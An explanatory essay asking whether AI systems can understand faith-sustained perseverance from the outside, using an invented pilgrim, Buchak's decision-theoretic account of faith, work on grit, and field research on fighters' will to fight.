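# Whether AI can understand faith, perseverance and other human values from the outside

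## The question and the distinctions it needs

People sometimes persevere through great hardship because of a faith, a vow or a cause, and they often explain themselves in those terms. Philosophers, historians and anthropologists have long asked how far someone without the commitment can understand them. The question now applies to artificial intelligence (AI) too, because AI systems forecast what people do, process data from their phones and watches, and answer questions about why they act as they do. An outside observer here means a person or system that studies someone's conduct without sharing the values behind it.

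In an invented case, a woman named Ana vows to God that she will walk to a distant shrine if her gravely ill brother lives. He lives, and she walks the whole thirty-day pilgrimage on an injured knee. A phone and a watch record her route, pace and heart rate. When a friend later asks why she did not stop, she says that she had promised and that her brother was alive. Her persistence fits one practical sense of faith, which is a readiness to act on a claim or rely on a person without waiting for more evidence, and to keep doing so when doubts arise.

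### Four things an observer might achieve

Someone watching Ana's walk could predict what she will do, state the reason she acted on, grasp why that reason matters to her, or value it as she does. Each of these can occur without the ones listed after it, though they are easy to confuse.

Prediction requires the least understanding. By the end of the second week, a simple program could use Ana's records to forecast that she will set out at about seven, cover some twenty kilometres and slow down on the descents. The forecast doesn't depend on her vow, and it would work equally well for a walker with the same knee problem who had made a bet. Real pilgrims on a single route do differ in their declared motives. *Social and religious factors in pilgrimages on the Way of Saint James* (Omelan, Furgała-Selezniow and Jankun-Woźnicka, 2025) reports, from the records of the pilgrim office at Santiago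 de Compostela in Spain, that about 5–10% of registered pilgrims gave a non-religious motive between 2003 and 2019, and about 20% did after the pandemic. In the paper's survey of 278 members of a Polish pilgrims' group, more than 90% were believers, yet nearly three quarters had walked for a mixture of religious and non-religious reasons, so knowing that a walker believes is not enough to know why she walks. About 80% of the group covered between 16 and 30 kilometres a day, but the figures do not establish that devout and secular walkers have identical step counts.

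The reason Ana acted on is her motivating reason, the consideration in the light of which she acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes motivating reasons from normative reasons, which are facts that favour an action, and from explanatory reasons, which are facts that explain it. Shakespeare's Othello kills Desdemona in the light of her supposed infidelity. She has been faithful, so her infidelity is not a fact and cannot favour the killing. The fact that he believes she betrayed him explains it. Ana's motivating reason is that she promised. Someone who attributes the walk to her upbringing or her stubborn temperament may explain it correctly and still miss her reason. On this strict usage, gratitude is not her motivating reason either; her reason is what she is grateful for, her brother's recovery.

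A reported reason is the reason a person gives when asked why they acted, and it may not be the one that motivated them. In the encyclopedia's example, someone hoovers early in the morning, knowing that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. They may think they have both reasons but act on only one. Ana might also have wanted a month away from her job. If so, her remark about the promise could be the whole truth, part of it, or a respectable substitute, and her friend cannot tell which from the remark alone.

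Someone can state a person's reason correctly and still be baffled by it. A hostel clerk might hear about the vow, believe Ana, and accurately tell his colleagues that she is walking because she promised, yet not see why such a promise should count for more than a damaged knee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives a similar example from the philosopher Bradford Skow, in which a person knows that litmus paper turned red because it touched acid but still does not understand why it turned red. Other philosophers reply that such cases involve some understanding, though perhaps not much.

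The clerk has missed the first-person meaning of the walk. An action's first-person meaning is what the person doing it understands it to be, and why it matters to them. The clerk sees a woman making an injury worse, but Ana sees herself as keeping her word. To her, turning back would mean accepting her brother's life and then refusing to give thanks for it. The nineteenth-century German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey thought that we understand an episode in someone's life only when we see how it helps realise that person's basic values.

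Some philosophers would say that the clerk has not fully stated the reason. They hold that stating someone's motivating reason involves showing what the person saw in the action, which makes the action intelligible. Warren Quinn imagined someone who turns on a radio simply because he is disposed to, and sees no point in it. Such a person hardly seems to act for a reason. If these philosophers are right, the clerk has the correct words but understands only part of what they convey.

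Another dispute is whether grasping why something matters differs in kind from the understanding that supports prediction. The philosopher Stephen Grimm thinks it does, and *On understanding people, structure, desires, and ourselves* (Morales-Carbonell, 2021) sets out his distinction. The first kind of understanding is seeing how the parts of a system depend on one another, well enough to predict how changing one part will affect the rest. We understand a pair of scissors this way, and we can understand a person's beliefs and desires this way too. The second kind is seeing how the person's goal could be worth wanting. Someone might have a complete and coherent map of Ana's beliefs and desires and still lack the second kind of understanding.

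Morales-Carbonell doubts that the gap is so wide. He points out that we judge what another person can desire from their past conduct, from the conduct of people like them, and by imagining situations, and that we discover our own capacities for desire in much the same way. On his account, many of Grimm's cases involve a grasp of structure after all, leaving a narrower way of understanding people: bringing oneself to desire what they desire. If Morales-Carbonell is right, an AI system that became good enough at mapping how people's attitudes fit together could partly grasp why a vow matters, without a separate faculty for it.

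In *Rationalizing Inquiry and Historical Understanding*, O'Brien asks more of the observer. She draws on the work of Svetlana Alexievich, the Belarusian writer who builds her books from the testimony of ordinary people, and argues that a reader gains one specific kind of understanding only by evaluating the speakers' reasons and actions. To understand Ana in this way, a reader would have to consider whether her promise was a good reason to walk on that knee, not just read that she made it.

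Evaluating a reason, even favourably, still falls short of valuing what lies behind it. A secular doctor might see exactly why Ana could not turn back, admire her for it, and feel no inclination ever to make or keep a vow to God. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, discusses the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's account of the difference. On that account, to value something for its own sake is to meet four conditions:

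- believing that it is good or worthy;
- being prone to a range of emotions about it;
- experiencing those emotions as appropriate;
- being disposed to treat considerations about it as reasons for action.

Ana meets all four conditions for her vow. She thinks vows matter, would feel shame if she went home, would think she deserved it, and gets up each morning and walks. The doctor may meet only the belief condition. Kubala borrows a less dramatic example from Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, who notes that a person can judge the Icelandic sagas valuable without being emotionally invested in them.

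Other philosophers analyze valuing differently. Michael Smith wrote that valuing something is just believing it valuable, so anyone who came to believe in the worth of Ana's vow would value it. Kubala thinks that people can value what they do not believe to be valuable. His example is Rafael, who considers professional football a waste of time but gets caught up in a tournament, suffers when his side loses, finds his disappointment fitting, and still denies that the sport has any worth. On Kubala's amended account, a person's values are the things that engage their feelings and guide their choices, whether or not they would defend them in argument. Researchers who compare populations use a looser definition. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) describes human values as "socially and culturally shaped principles that guide human judgments, preferences, and behaviors", which includes Ana's reverence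 for vows but does not require any particular feeling about them.

Someone can also share a person's values without being better at predicting what she will do. A nun who reveres vows exactly as Ana does may forecast tomorrow's distance less accurately than a program with two weeks of data.

### The evidence an AI system can have

AI systems can have three kinds of evidence about someone like Ana: sensor data, records of her choices, and text that people have written.

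Sensor data are physical records, such as video, location, movement and heart rate, that don't include the person's own account. *OpenMHC* (2026), a research project on data from phones and watches, lists nineteen channels, including steps, distance, flights climbed, heart rate, energy use and sleep. Ten of the channels are types of workout, such as cycling, yoga and strength training. Ana's pilgrimage would fit best under "Walking".

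Researchers can infer a great deal about the body from such records. Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensor Data*, trained a model on more than 2.5 billion hours of records from about 162,000 people who had joined a health study run by Apple. The model's input was a week of hourly values for 27 measures. The researchers tested it on 57 health-related tasks, such as detecting pregnancy or a history of smoking. Eight of the measures concern gait and mobility, including step length, unevenness of stride and speed on stairs, so an injured knee might well show up in them. Erturk and colleagues call the measures "behavioral data", although none of them is the wearer's own account of what he or she was doing.

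Adding language to sensor data does not by itself provide such an account. *SensorLM* (2025) pairs wearable data with written captions, but its sample captions restate the signal, as in "A peak is detected for steps at minute 720" (noon). If Ana hurried the last few hundred metres to a chapel and arrived at noon, a caption like this would mention the hurry but not the chapel.

Records of choices add the alternatives a person passed over. Ana's would include the hostel beds she booked, the knee brace she bought and the bus she could have taken on the worst day but did not. Behavioural data is a broader term for records of what people do, choose and say, so Ana's answer to her friend is behavioural data but not sensor data.

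A large language model is an AI system that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. During training, the model receives a stretch of writing and assigns a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word the author wrote more probable, and repeats this across the text. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out that because the probabilities depend on what people wrote, they implicitly depend on the values that guided the writers. For example, a model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will in practice never produce "OK", and "evil" is among its more likely continuations.

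A language model differs considerably from a system that has only sensor data. To complete the text "I kept walking on my bad knee because" well, a language model needs some command of the reasons pilgrims give, which it can learn from their diaries, letters and online posts. A model trained only on pace and heart rate has no such sentences to learn from, and its training does not reward getting the reason right.

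The language model, however, learns from reported reasons, and only those of people who wrote them down. It may also fail to cover the range of human outlooks. *Do LLMs Have Values?* compared language models' answers with human answers from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs and attitudes, and found that advanced models do not reflect the diversity of human values. A system that leans towards a narrow set of outlooks could describe Ana badly if hers is not among them. Fluent description also does not show that the system holds the values it describes. According to *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), it remains unclear whether language models only describe human values or also act on them in concrete decisions.

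### Three questions

If a system can predict what people do, has it captured the reasons they give for doing it? One can argue that a good enough predictor must have. Suppose that on the twentieth day a priest releases Ana from her vow. She may go home, while the walker with a bet will carry on. A system that predicts both correctly, here and under every other change of circumstances, would seem to contain something that corresponds to the vow. An opponent can answer that statistical associations may produce correct forecasts without amounting to a reason that anyone could recognise as Ana's. A more guarded position is that prediction captures reasons only as far as the tests include cases in which different reasons lead to different conduct. All three positions face a further difficulty, which is that people may not have acted for the reasons they give.

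Can anyone work out what an action means to the person doing it from behaviour or sensor records alone? Perhaps it takes only enough data, since what the walk means to Ana should affect what she does, avoids and returns to. Perhaps data is enough only when combined with assumptions about how people plan and what a vow is. One reason to think so is a mathematical proof that the same behaviour is compatible with many different sets of values. Or perhaps no record, however complete, would be enough, because the meaning of an act is not the kind of thing a record contains. The answer could also differ between heart rates and conversations, since people can say in conversation what their actions mean to them.

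Can an AI system model values it does not share? If the secular doctor really does grasp why the vow matters to Ana, then a person can understand a value without sharing it, and an AI system might too. A skeptic could accept that the system predicts accurately and states people's reasons correctly, but deny that it grasps why those reasons matter. A stricter critic could argue that the word "vow" means little to anything that has never felt bound by one, so the system would understand little of even its correct statements. It is also questionable whether "outside" describes a language model, which may have no values of its own but learned to write from the sentences of people who had them.

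## What faith-sustained perseverance is

Ana might keep walking because she has faith. She might also continue out of pride or routine, because she has persuaded herself that her knee is fine, or because she cannot bear to waste the four hundred kilometres she has already covered. Philosophers disagree about what would make faith the correct explanation. Some think of faith mainly as a way of handling evidence and others as a way of relying on someone, and it is unclear how much of either is plain determination.

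### Committing without waiting for more evidence

The most detailed account comes from Lara Buchak, who works on decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. *Can it be Rational to have Faith?* (Buchak 2012) treats faith in God and faith that a car will start as the same attitude. In both cases, someone takes a risk on a claim, which means doing something they prefer to an alternative if the claim is true but not if it is false. Telling a friend a secret, for example, is a risk on the claim that the friend will keep it. The person must also care whether the claim is true, and their evidence must leave it open. We might tell a worried student that we have faith she passed her exam, but not once she has shown us her grade.

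Buchak rejects three interpretations of the common claim that faith goes beyond the evidence. The first is that the faithful believe a claim more strongly than they think the evidence warrants. She doubts that many people could do this knowingly, whereas faith is common. The second is that they only act as if they were more confident than they are. If so, they ought to overstate their confidence when asked about it, and a person who acted as if certain of God's existence ought to stake a million dollars on it to win a penny. The third is that they start out certain and interpret all later evidence in that light. Then nothing they did would feel risky to them, although a leap of faith does feel risky.

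She herself proposes that people with faith stop looking for evidence to decide whether to act. A man who has faith in his wife's fidelity doesn't hire an investigator, and if he comes across an envelope that contains the answer, he leaves it closed. More exactly, a person expresses faith in a claim by an act if the act is a risk on the claim being true and the person would rather commit to it now than examine more evidence before deciding. The person can still look at evidence for other purposes. A churchgoer may search the historical record on the resurrection to convince a friend, provided his own churchgoing doesn't depend on what he finds.

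In Ana's case, the claim might be that God exists and heard her promise. If that is true, she would rather walk than go home, and if it is false, she is ruining her knee for nothing. She has faith, in Buchak's sense, if she would rather commit to the walk than first read up on whether prayer helps the sick.

### Why free evidence is normally worth having

On the standard theory of rational choice, a person never gains anything by refusing free information. The theory uses credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1, and utilities, which are numbers for how much someone values an outcome. To find an act's expected utility, we multiply the utility of each possible outcome by the person's credence that it will happen, then add up the results. A rational person picks the act with the highest total.

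I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers expected utility for someone who chooses in this way. If at least one possible result would change what they do, looking first is usually better, and if no result would, looking makes no difference. The reasoning is short. Someone who decides now must choose one act to cover every result that a test might produce. Someone who tests first can choose the best act for each result, and can still choose the same act every time. In symbols, where e stands for a possible result:

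Σ P(e) × max EU(act given e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × EU(act given e)

The left side is the value of testing first, and the right side is the value of the best act available now.

Waiting for evidence often has drawbacks, however. A prospective spouse may have given an ultimatum, or patients may die while the driver checks the van. Buchak shows that the drawbacks of delay can make faith rational even on the standard theory, particularly when the person is already confident and any contrary evidence would be weak. But a husband who leaves the envelope closed only because he is in a hurry doesn't seem to have much faith in his wife. Buchak therefore also looks for cases in which it is rational to turn down evidence that is available without delay, effort or expense.

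### Risk-weighted expected utility

An MIT OpenCourseWare handout on Buchak introduces her alternative with a coin toss. One deal gives 10 units of utility on tails and nothing on heads, and the other gives 5 either way. Both have an expected utility of 5, yet many people would take the certain 5. Buchak thinks this can be rational, because a person may reasonably give more weight to how badly things could go.

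Her theory ranks the outcomes of an act from worst to best. We start with the utility of the worst outcome, which the person is sure to get at least. For each better outcome we add its gain over the next worse one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well:

REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The function r describes the person's attitude to risk. It runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never decreases. If r(p) is p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is p squared, the person discounts uncertain gains, and the coin toss is worth only 0.25 × 10 = 2.5.

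Suppose that acting on a claim X is worth 10 if X is true and 0 if it is false, and that a safe option is worth 6. The person has a credence of 0.9 in X and squares her probabilities. Acting now scores 0.81 × 10 = 8.10, so she prefers it to the safe option.

Someone then offers her a free test that comes out positive with probability 0.95 if X is true and 0.8 if X is false. A negative result would lower her credence in X to 0.045 ÷ 0.065, or about 0.69. Acting would then score only 4.79, so she would take the safe option, which scores 6. After a positive result, she would act.

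| Case | Probability | Payoff if she acts now | Payoff if she tests first |
|---|---|---|---|
| X true, test positive | 0.855 | 10 | 10 |
| X true, test negative | 0.045 | 10 | 6 |
| X false, test positive | 0.080 | 0 | 0 |
| X false, test negative | 0.020 | 0 | 6 |

If she tests first, she has a 0.92 chance of getting at least 6 and a 0.855 chance of getting 10. The value of this plan is 0.92² × 6 + 0.855² × 4 = 5.08 + 2.92, or about 8.00. She declines the test because this is less than 8.10.

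An ordinary expected-utility maximiser with the same beliefs would be indifferent between taking the test and not taking it, because he would act whatever it showed. Even after a negative result, acting would be worth 6.92 to him, compared with 6 for not acting. His expected utility is 9 with or without the test.

Good's argument fails for the risk-avoidant person because the value of her plan isn't a simple average of the values of its branches. Under the standard theory, the best choice after a negative result is also the best thing to have planned for that result. Under Buchak's, the weight of a payoff depends on where it ranks among all the payoffs the plan might yield. Planning to switch to the safe option after a negative result raises her chance of getting at least 6 from 0.90 to 0.92, which adds about 0.22 to the score, but lowers her chance of getting the full 10 from 0.90 to 0.855,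 which subtracts about 0.32. So before the test, she doesn't want to switch. After a negative result she would want to, and she can prevent that by declining the test.

The result depends on the test being poor. If the test had only a 0.1 probability of coming out positive when X was false, testing first would score about 8.80 and she would take the test. If the test were so weak that she would act even after a negative result, she would be indifferent to taking it. Free evidence is worth refusing only when it is strong enough to change her mind but too weak to show that changing it was right.

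*Faith and steadfastness in the face of counter-evidence* (Buchak, 2017) gives an example with the same structure. Mary is choosing a business partner, and her colleague Andy is under investigation for fraud. Partnering with Andy is worth 9 if he is innocent and −1 if he is guilty, while partnering with the reliable Bob is worth 7. Mary's credence in Andy's innocence is 0.9, and a finding of guilt would lower it only to 0.83. If r(p) is again p squared, choosing Andy now scores 7.1 and waiting for the investigation's report scores 7.05. The margin is even smaller than in the example above, and an ordinary maximiser would again choose Andy whatever the report concluded.

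### Keeping a commitment when doubts arise

Declining a test takes a moment, but Ana has to keep going for thirty days and can't avoid evidence along the way. Buchak's later paper therefore adds the condition that the person would follow through even if contrary evidence came in. Faith can then be strong in how much a person stakes on a claim or in how much contrary evidence they would persist through, and someone whose faith is strong in one way may have weak faith in the other.

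Following through is harder to justify than committing. Before the person in the worked example sees the result, she judges it best to act whatever it is. After a negative result, acting scores 4.79 and stopping scores 6, so she would rather stop. Buchak argues that no neutral standpoint can settle which preference she should follow. The later one rests on more evidence, but that evidence may be misleading. Some misleading evidence is almost certain to turn up in a long project, so a person who always acted on her current assessment might never finish one.

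On this view, a vow is useful because it penalizes quitting. If the penalty for breaking her commitment were more than about 1.2 units, the safe option would no longer look better to the person in the example after the bad result. Buchak makes the same point about marriages and convents, where people take their vows in public. She adds that this penalty can't be what makes it rational to commit in the first place. People for whom a vow is a sacred value, which they refuse to trade for money or other material goods, may not think of breaking it as a loss to be weighed against gains.

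A person can keep faith without deceiving herself. In Buchak's main account, Mary lowers her credence when the report goes against Andy, but stays with him anyway. This could be called a failure of integrity, since her actions no longer match her beliefs, and Buchak accepts that something is lost. She thinks people sometimes have to choose between being consistent at a moment and being consistent over a life, and that either choice can be rational. But if Mary found conclusive proof of fraud, Buchak thinks she ought to leave.

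### Reliance, grit and resolve

Daniel Howard-Snyder and Daniel McKaughan start from relationships. In *Faith and resilience* (2021), they define having faith in someone for something as being disposed to rely on them to come through, with resilience in the face of challenges, because of a positive stance towards their coming through. The stance has two parts. The person with faith must represent the other as coming through, for example by believing, hoping or assuming that they will. They must also favour this outcome in some way, even if only indirectly. A drug user who doesn't want to stop, but wants to want to, might still have faith in himself to stop.

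They distinguish faith from faithfulness, which matters for Ana. Faith is resilient reliance on someone else, and faithfulness is being resiliently reliable oneself. A pilgrim who trusts God to look after her brother has faith, while one who keeps walking because she gave her word is primarily being faithful. Most people who keep a vow to God presumably do both, but someone could keep such a vow scrupulously while relying on God very little.

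Neither account deals directly with Ana's most pressing doubt, which is whether she can reach the shrine at all. Her bad knee is good evidence that she can't, though it is hardly evidence against the existence of God. In *Grit* (2019), Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul point out that people often abandon a difficult goal they value as much as ever, because setbacks have convinced them that they won't succeed. Those who persevere tend to respond to the same setbacks differently.

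This makes grit different from willpower, at least as many philosophers and psychologists picture it. Morton and Paul cite the philosopher Richard Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) among the works that compare the will to a muscle, which grows stronger with exercise and tires with overuse. Willpower of this kind helps people keep their resolutions when tempted. It would get Ana out of a warm bed at six in the morning. But someone who stays in bed one day can start again the next, since temptations pass. An athlete who becomes a coach after injuring the same hamstring for the fourth time has drawn a conclusion from the evidence rather than given in to temptation.

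A person could avoid drawing such conclusions by refusing to reconsider. The philosopher Michael Bratman holds that an intention normally resists reconsideration, and that we are generally better off for it. But he thinks we should reconsider when the world turns out differently from what we expected, as it does when we discover that we lack the ability to do what we intended. Berislav Marušić argues that someone who sincerely resolves to do something that is up to them should believe that they will do it, whatever the statistics on people like them. Morton and Paul reply that it is usually unclear whether the action is up to them. Ana, for example, may be sincere and still not know whether her knee will hold.

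Their own answer concerns a person's evidential threshold, which is how much evidence she needs before changing her mind. They think rational people can set it at different levels, and that committing to a goal raises it. A graduate student with a poor mark and several missed deadlines may still think she will finish while an impartial observer with the same facts has begun to doubt it, and both may be rational. The benefits of persevering can influence where the threshold lies, but only within the range that is reasonable on other grounds, and they are never evidence that she will succeed. People living in poverty or facing severe discrimination may do better with a lower threshold, since persisting with a failing plan could harm them far more.

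If this is right, an observer who reasons correctly from Ana's gait and pace could become sure, long before Ana does, that she will fail, even though Ana has made no mistake.

The experimental evidence that Morton and Paul cite is indirect. Men usually outscore women on tests of mentally rotating objects, but the gap largely disappeared when the psychologists Zachary Estes and Sydney Felker required everyone to answer every question. This fits the idea that low confidence leads people to give up, though giving up on a puzzle after a few minutes is very different from giving up on a month-long journey. A replication attempt across many laboratories, which Martin Hagger and colleagues published in 2016, cast doubt on the finding that self-control runs down with use, and so on the picture of willpower as a muscle. Howard-Snyder and McKaughan think it plausible that people who readily put their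 faith in others are less fickle because they are resilient, but they add that psychologists had not yet done the studies that would show it.

### Faith and its neighbours

Stubbornness is the hardest trait to distinguish from faith. Suppose a surgeon warns Ana on the fifteenth day that another week could damage her knee for good, and she thanks him and walks on. On Buchak's account, the more contrary evidence she would withstand, the stronger her faith, so a person whom nothing could stop would have very strong faith. Buchak would call that faith irrational but still count it as faith. The surgeon's warning, though, gives Ana a stronger reason to stop without telling her anything about God, and Buchak confines her analysis to changes in evidence, though she suggests that faith may also require following through when one's preferences change for other reasons. A man who keeps walking because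 turning back would prove his brother-in-law right is a clearer case of mere stubbornness, since he isn't staking anything on God or relying on anyone.

Habit can look exactly like faith when nothing is going wrong. A monk who has risen for prayers at four every morning for forty years may no longer ask himself why. Buchak expects faith to become less active over time in favourable cases. Early on, contrary evidence can make it sensible to quit. In the middle period, faith keeps people going when they would otherwise stop. Eventually they have so much evidence that they would continue even without a commitment. The monk may have reached that last stage, or he may have lost his faith years ago and kept the routine. Buchak, like Howard-Snyder and McKaughan, defines faith partly by what a person is disposed to do, so whether the monk has faith depends partly on how he would respond to a serious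 challenge, which he may not know himself.

A wishful thinker believes something because she wants it to be true. Mary doesn't, since she lowers her credence when the evidence turns against Andy. A novelist who still expects to be published after thirty rejections is a harder case. If her threshold is higher because she cares about the goal, her wishes have partly influenced her belief. Morton and Paul can reply that her belief still rests on the evidence, and that past a certain point they would call her optimism delusional. But in the middle range, where reasonable people differ, it is hard to see how she could tell from the inside whether she is thinking wishfully. Paul later became more cautious. In *Plan B* (2022), according to its PhilArchive summary, she argues that when the evidence is unfavourable we should be at most agnostic about whether we will succeed.

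That leaves the reluctance to waste past effort, which economists call the sunk-cost fallacy. Ana might say on the twentieth day that she has come too far to stop. To test whether the distance is her reason, we could imagine that she had travelled the first four hundred kilometres by bus. If she would then go home, she was trying not to waste her effort, but if she would still walk the rest, her reason may be the vow, since a promise binds her however little effort she has made. The two motives can also mix. Buchak cites Thomas Kelly's argument that it can be rational to carry on so that one's past efforts will not have been in vain. A pilgrim who thinks of the whole walk as a gift to God may reasonably feel that she has given nothing if she stops halfway.

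### Does the model describe faith?

On Buchak's definition, two people can have the same evidence, credences and values, and do the same thing, while only one of them shows faith. Ann tells Dan her secret straight away, while Erin asks a third party about him first and then tells him. If asking is free and could change their minds, Ann and Erin can both be rational if Ann is more cautious about risk. It seems strange to call Ann more cautious when she has just confided in a friend. Someone who is too cautious, however, would not act at all. In the worked example, a person with r(p) equal to the fifth power of p would score acting at 5.90 and take the safe option from the start.

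Buchak can answer that the formula was never meant to define faith. Her definition doesn't mention attitudes to risk, and the formula only shows when a preference for committing early is coherent. That is an achievement, because I. J. Good's theorem had suggested that such a preference is never coherent when evidence is free. But the formula doesn't explain why the person has the preference. An investor who knows that she panics easily might buy shares and refuse to read the daily news about them. She takes a risk on a claim that she hopes is true, commits before seeing more evidence, and plans to hold on through bad news. She meets Buchak's conditions, yet we could describe her completely as someone who manages her nerves. Howard-Snyder and McKaughan's account goes further, because it requires the resilience to come from a positive stance towards the one relied on. Even so, the investor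 may meet this requirement if she likes the company enough.

Faith in a person fits the model less well than faith that something is so. Buchak reduces the first to the second by saying that to have faith in someone is to have faith, expressed by some act, that a favourable claim about them is true. She says that a wife whose husband checks up on her can rightly complain that he lacked faith in her, but later suggests that such complaints are usually about other things, such as his thinking too poorly of her or caring too little about the marriage. But a wife could be hurt that her husband opened the envelope even if she knew that he loved her and was 99% sure of her. If so, looking is itself a small betrayal, and risk alone doesn't explain why. *The Moral and Evidential Requirements of Faith* (Malcolm, 2019) argues instead from morality, claiming that the moral demands to have faith can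 warrant keeping it despite contrary evidence.

Faith can also matter when no action depends on it. Andy's friend Sarah isn't going into business with him, but he would be disappointed if she merely kept an open mind about whether he committed fraud. Buchak replies that believing can itself be a kind of risky act, since the believer may gain a truth or fall into error. Sarah could then keep believing that Andy is innocent even as her credence in his innocence falls. This accounts for the case, but it makes her loyalty depend on how she weighs truth against error, when Andy probably hoped it depended more on her regard for him.

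Buchak's model fits faith in God best when someone is deciding whether to begin a religious life. Her example is a person who might become a monk and who has good but inconclusive evidence that God exists. It is less clear that people with faith must always stop enquiring. In the Bible, Job loses his children, his wealth and his health, and demands that God answer him. If Job wants the answer in order to decide whether to go on worshipping, he lacks faith by Buchak's definition, although some philosophers regard his demand as an expression of great faith. An account based on reliance can more easily count him as faithful, since he is still turning to God for the answer. The same could be true of Ana if she spent the whole last week arguing with God about her knee.

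## What outside observers get wrong about committed people

Military analysts often have to judge how much hardship people will endure for a cause the analysts do not share. *Transcultural pathways to the will to fight* (Gómez, Vázquez and Atran, 2023) describes several cases in which American officials misjudged this. In 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State (ISIS) routed a US-backed Iraqi army that had far more men and weapons. President Obama accepted his intelligence director's conclusion that the United States had underestimated ISIS and overestimated the Iraqis. American intelligence agencies also thought the Afghan government's forces could hold out against the Taliban for up to two years after a US withdrawal, but they collapsed almost at once. The agencies made the opposite mistake with Ukraine, underestimating an ally. Before Russia invaded in 2022, senators heard that Kyiv would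 fall in three days. General Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, later admitted that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and that this "was a bad assessment".

General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, said of Afghanistan that the military could count trucks, guns and units, but "we can't measure a human heart from a machine". Obama's intelligence director had also called the will to fight "an imponderable".

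Gómez and colleagues think researchers can measure resolve. They think intelligence agencies misjudged it because they barely tried to measure it. The agencies accurately estimated Russian and Ukrainian military strength but made no comparable assessment of either side's resolve. The State Department's intelligence bureau did surmise that the Ukrainians would resist, in line with some opinion polls. The famous failures are therefore weak evidence of how well outsiders do when they ask people what they care about.

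The forecasts examined in congressional hearings are also a skewed sample, because Congress rarely holds hearings about forecasts that succeed. A collapse doesn't always mean that soldiers lacked conviction. Gómez and colleagues acknowledge that when outside support fades, grievances and social ties across the front line can undermine one side until its resistance collapses.

The Will to Fight Act, which two congressmen introduced in 2022 but Congress did not pass, described the will to fight as the resolve to continue "even when the expectation of success decreases" or the necessary sacrifices grow. This is close to Buchak's account of faith as a commitment that survives contrary evidence.

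### Asking fighters

The researchers' central idea is the devoted actor, a person who feels at one with a group and shares a sacred value with it. They call this feeling of oneness identity fusion, and measure it by showing people pictures of a small circle for the self and a large one for the group, overlapping to various degrees. Someone who picks the picture with the small circle entirely inside the large one counts as fused. People can also fuse with a leader or with a value such as democracy.

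To find out whether democracy was a sacred value for people in Spain, the researchers asked participants in one online study how much money they would need to abandon their position on it. The options went up to a million euros, and about 24% said no amount would be enough.

Spiritual formidability is the strength of conviction, values and character that lets a person or group endure in a conflict. It need not involve religion. Fighters from both ISIS and the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), a secular Marxist movement, thought it more important than weapons and numbers, and described it with phrases such as "what is in our heart". Physical formidability is the material capacity to do harm. People rate a group on either by moving a slider on a tablet to make a drawing of a man larger and more muscular or smaller and weaker. The two ratings differ only in the wording of the question.

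Gómez, Atran and seven co-authors used these measures at the front for *The devoted actor's will to fight and the spiritual dimension of human conflict* (2017). In February and March 2016 they interviewed 56 men who had fought ISIS at the village of Kudilah in northern Iraq, where some ninety ISIS fighters had faced several hundred opponents and more than half of the ninety had died. The interviewees were 19 Peshmerga (soldiers of the Kurdish regional government), 17 Kurds in the Iraqi army and 20 Sunni Arab militiamen.

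Each man named his sacred values, most often Kurdish identity, an independent Kurdistan or a united Iraq. The researchers then asked which of five things he would do for those values: die, let his family suffer, kill civilians, carry out a suicide attack, or torture women and children. His score was the number he said he would do. The Peshmerga averaged 2.56, the Kurds in the Iraqi army 1.82 and the militiamen 1.70.

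The men also had to imagine that a group they belonged to had abandoned one of their values, and then choose between the group and the value. About 59% put at least one value above their families. When the team gave a similar choice to Spaniards who were fused with their families and held a sacred value, more than three quarters chose their families. In both countries, those who chose the value were willing to sacrifice more for it.

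The fighters rated their own side's physical formidability at an average of 32 out of 100 and that of ISIS at 50. For spiritual formidability the averages were 86 and 88. The more a man favoured his own side over ISIS spiritually, the more sacrifices he tended to accept, with a correlation of 0.40. For physical formidability the correlation was 0.20, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size. Together, the two ratings accounted for only 19% of the variation in how many sacrifices the men accepted.

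The 2023 paper extends the work to 31 studies with nearly 12,000 participants in nine countries. The participants include 122 prisoners held in Spain for jihadist crimes, 152 imprisoned members of Latino gangs, 120 US Air Force cadets, Syrian refugees, and residents of Moroccan neighbourhoods with links to past bombings. In Ukraine, the researchers ran three online surveys: one shortly before the invasion, one during the first Russian offensive, and one eight months into the war.

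The researchers propose a sequence based on these studies, in which people fused with a group see it as spiritually strong, then trust it more, and then become readier to fight for it. They added trust after fighters and prisoners kept bringing it up unprompted. They report finding the full pattern 17 times in seven countries, including when people were devoted to democracy or an ally rather than their own country.

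### What people say they would do

Almost all of these results concern what people say they are willing to do. A man who tells an interviewer that he would die for Kurdistan may believe it and still flee in battle.

As a check, Gómez and Atran point out that the 29 of the 56 fighters who had been wounded expressed more willingness to make sacrifices than the others. This connects the answers to real events only loosely, because being wounded depends on luck and on where a man's unit is standing, and it may harden his attitude afterwards. Every interviewee had fought at Kudilah, so there were no deserters to compare with those who stayed. A second battle for the village began in late March, soon after the interviews, but the paper does not report how the interviewees fought in it.

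The five items in the sacrifice score correlate weakly with one another, with a reliability coefficient of 0.55, where researchers usually look for 0.7 or more. The score also mixes devotion with ruthlessness, so a man who would die for his cause but never harm a civilian scores lower than one who would do both, though he might be just as hard to force into retreat.

Only the last of the 2023 studies looked at what people had done. The researchers asked 717 people in Spain whether they had done anything to help Ukraine since the war began, and 48% said they had. About a quarter had given money, a similar share had sent food, and 2.2% had taken in a refugee. Those who felt more fused with Ukraine were more likely to have helped. But the researchers relied on participants' own accounts and asked about help and feelings in the same survey, so feeling closer to Ukraine could be a result of helping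 as well as a cause. The help people reported is also very different from fighting in a war.

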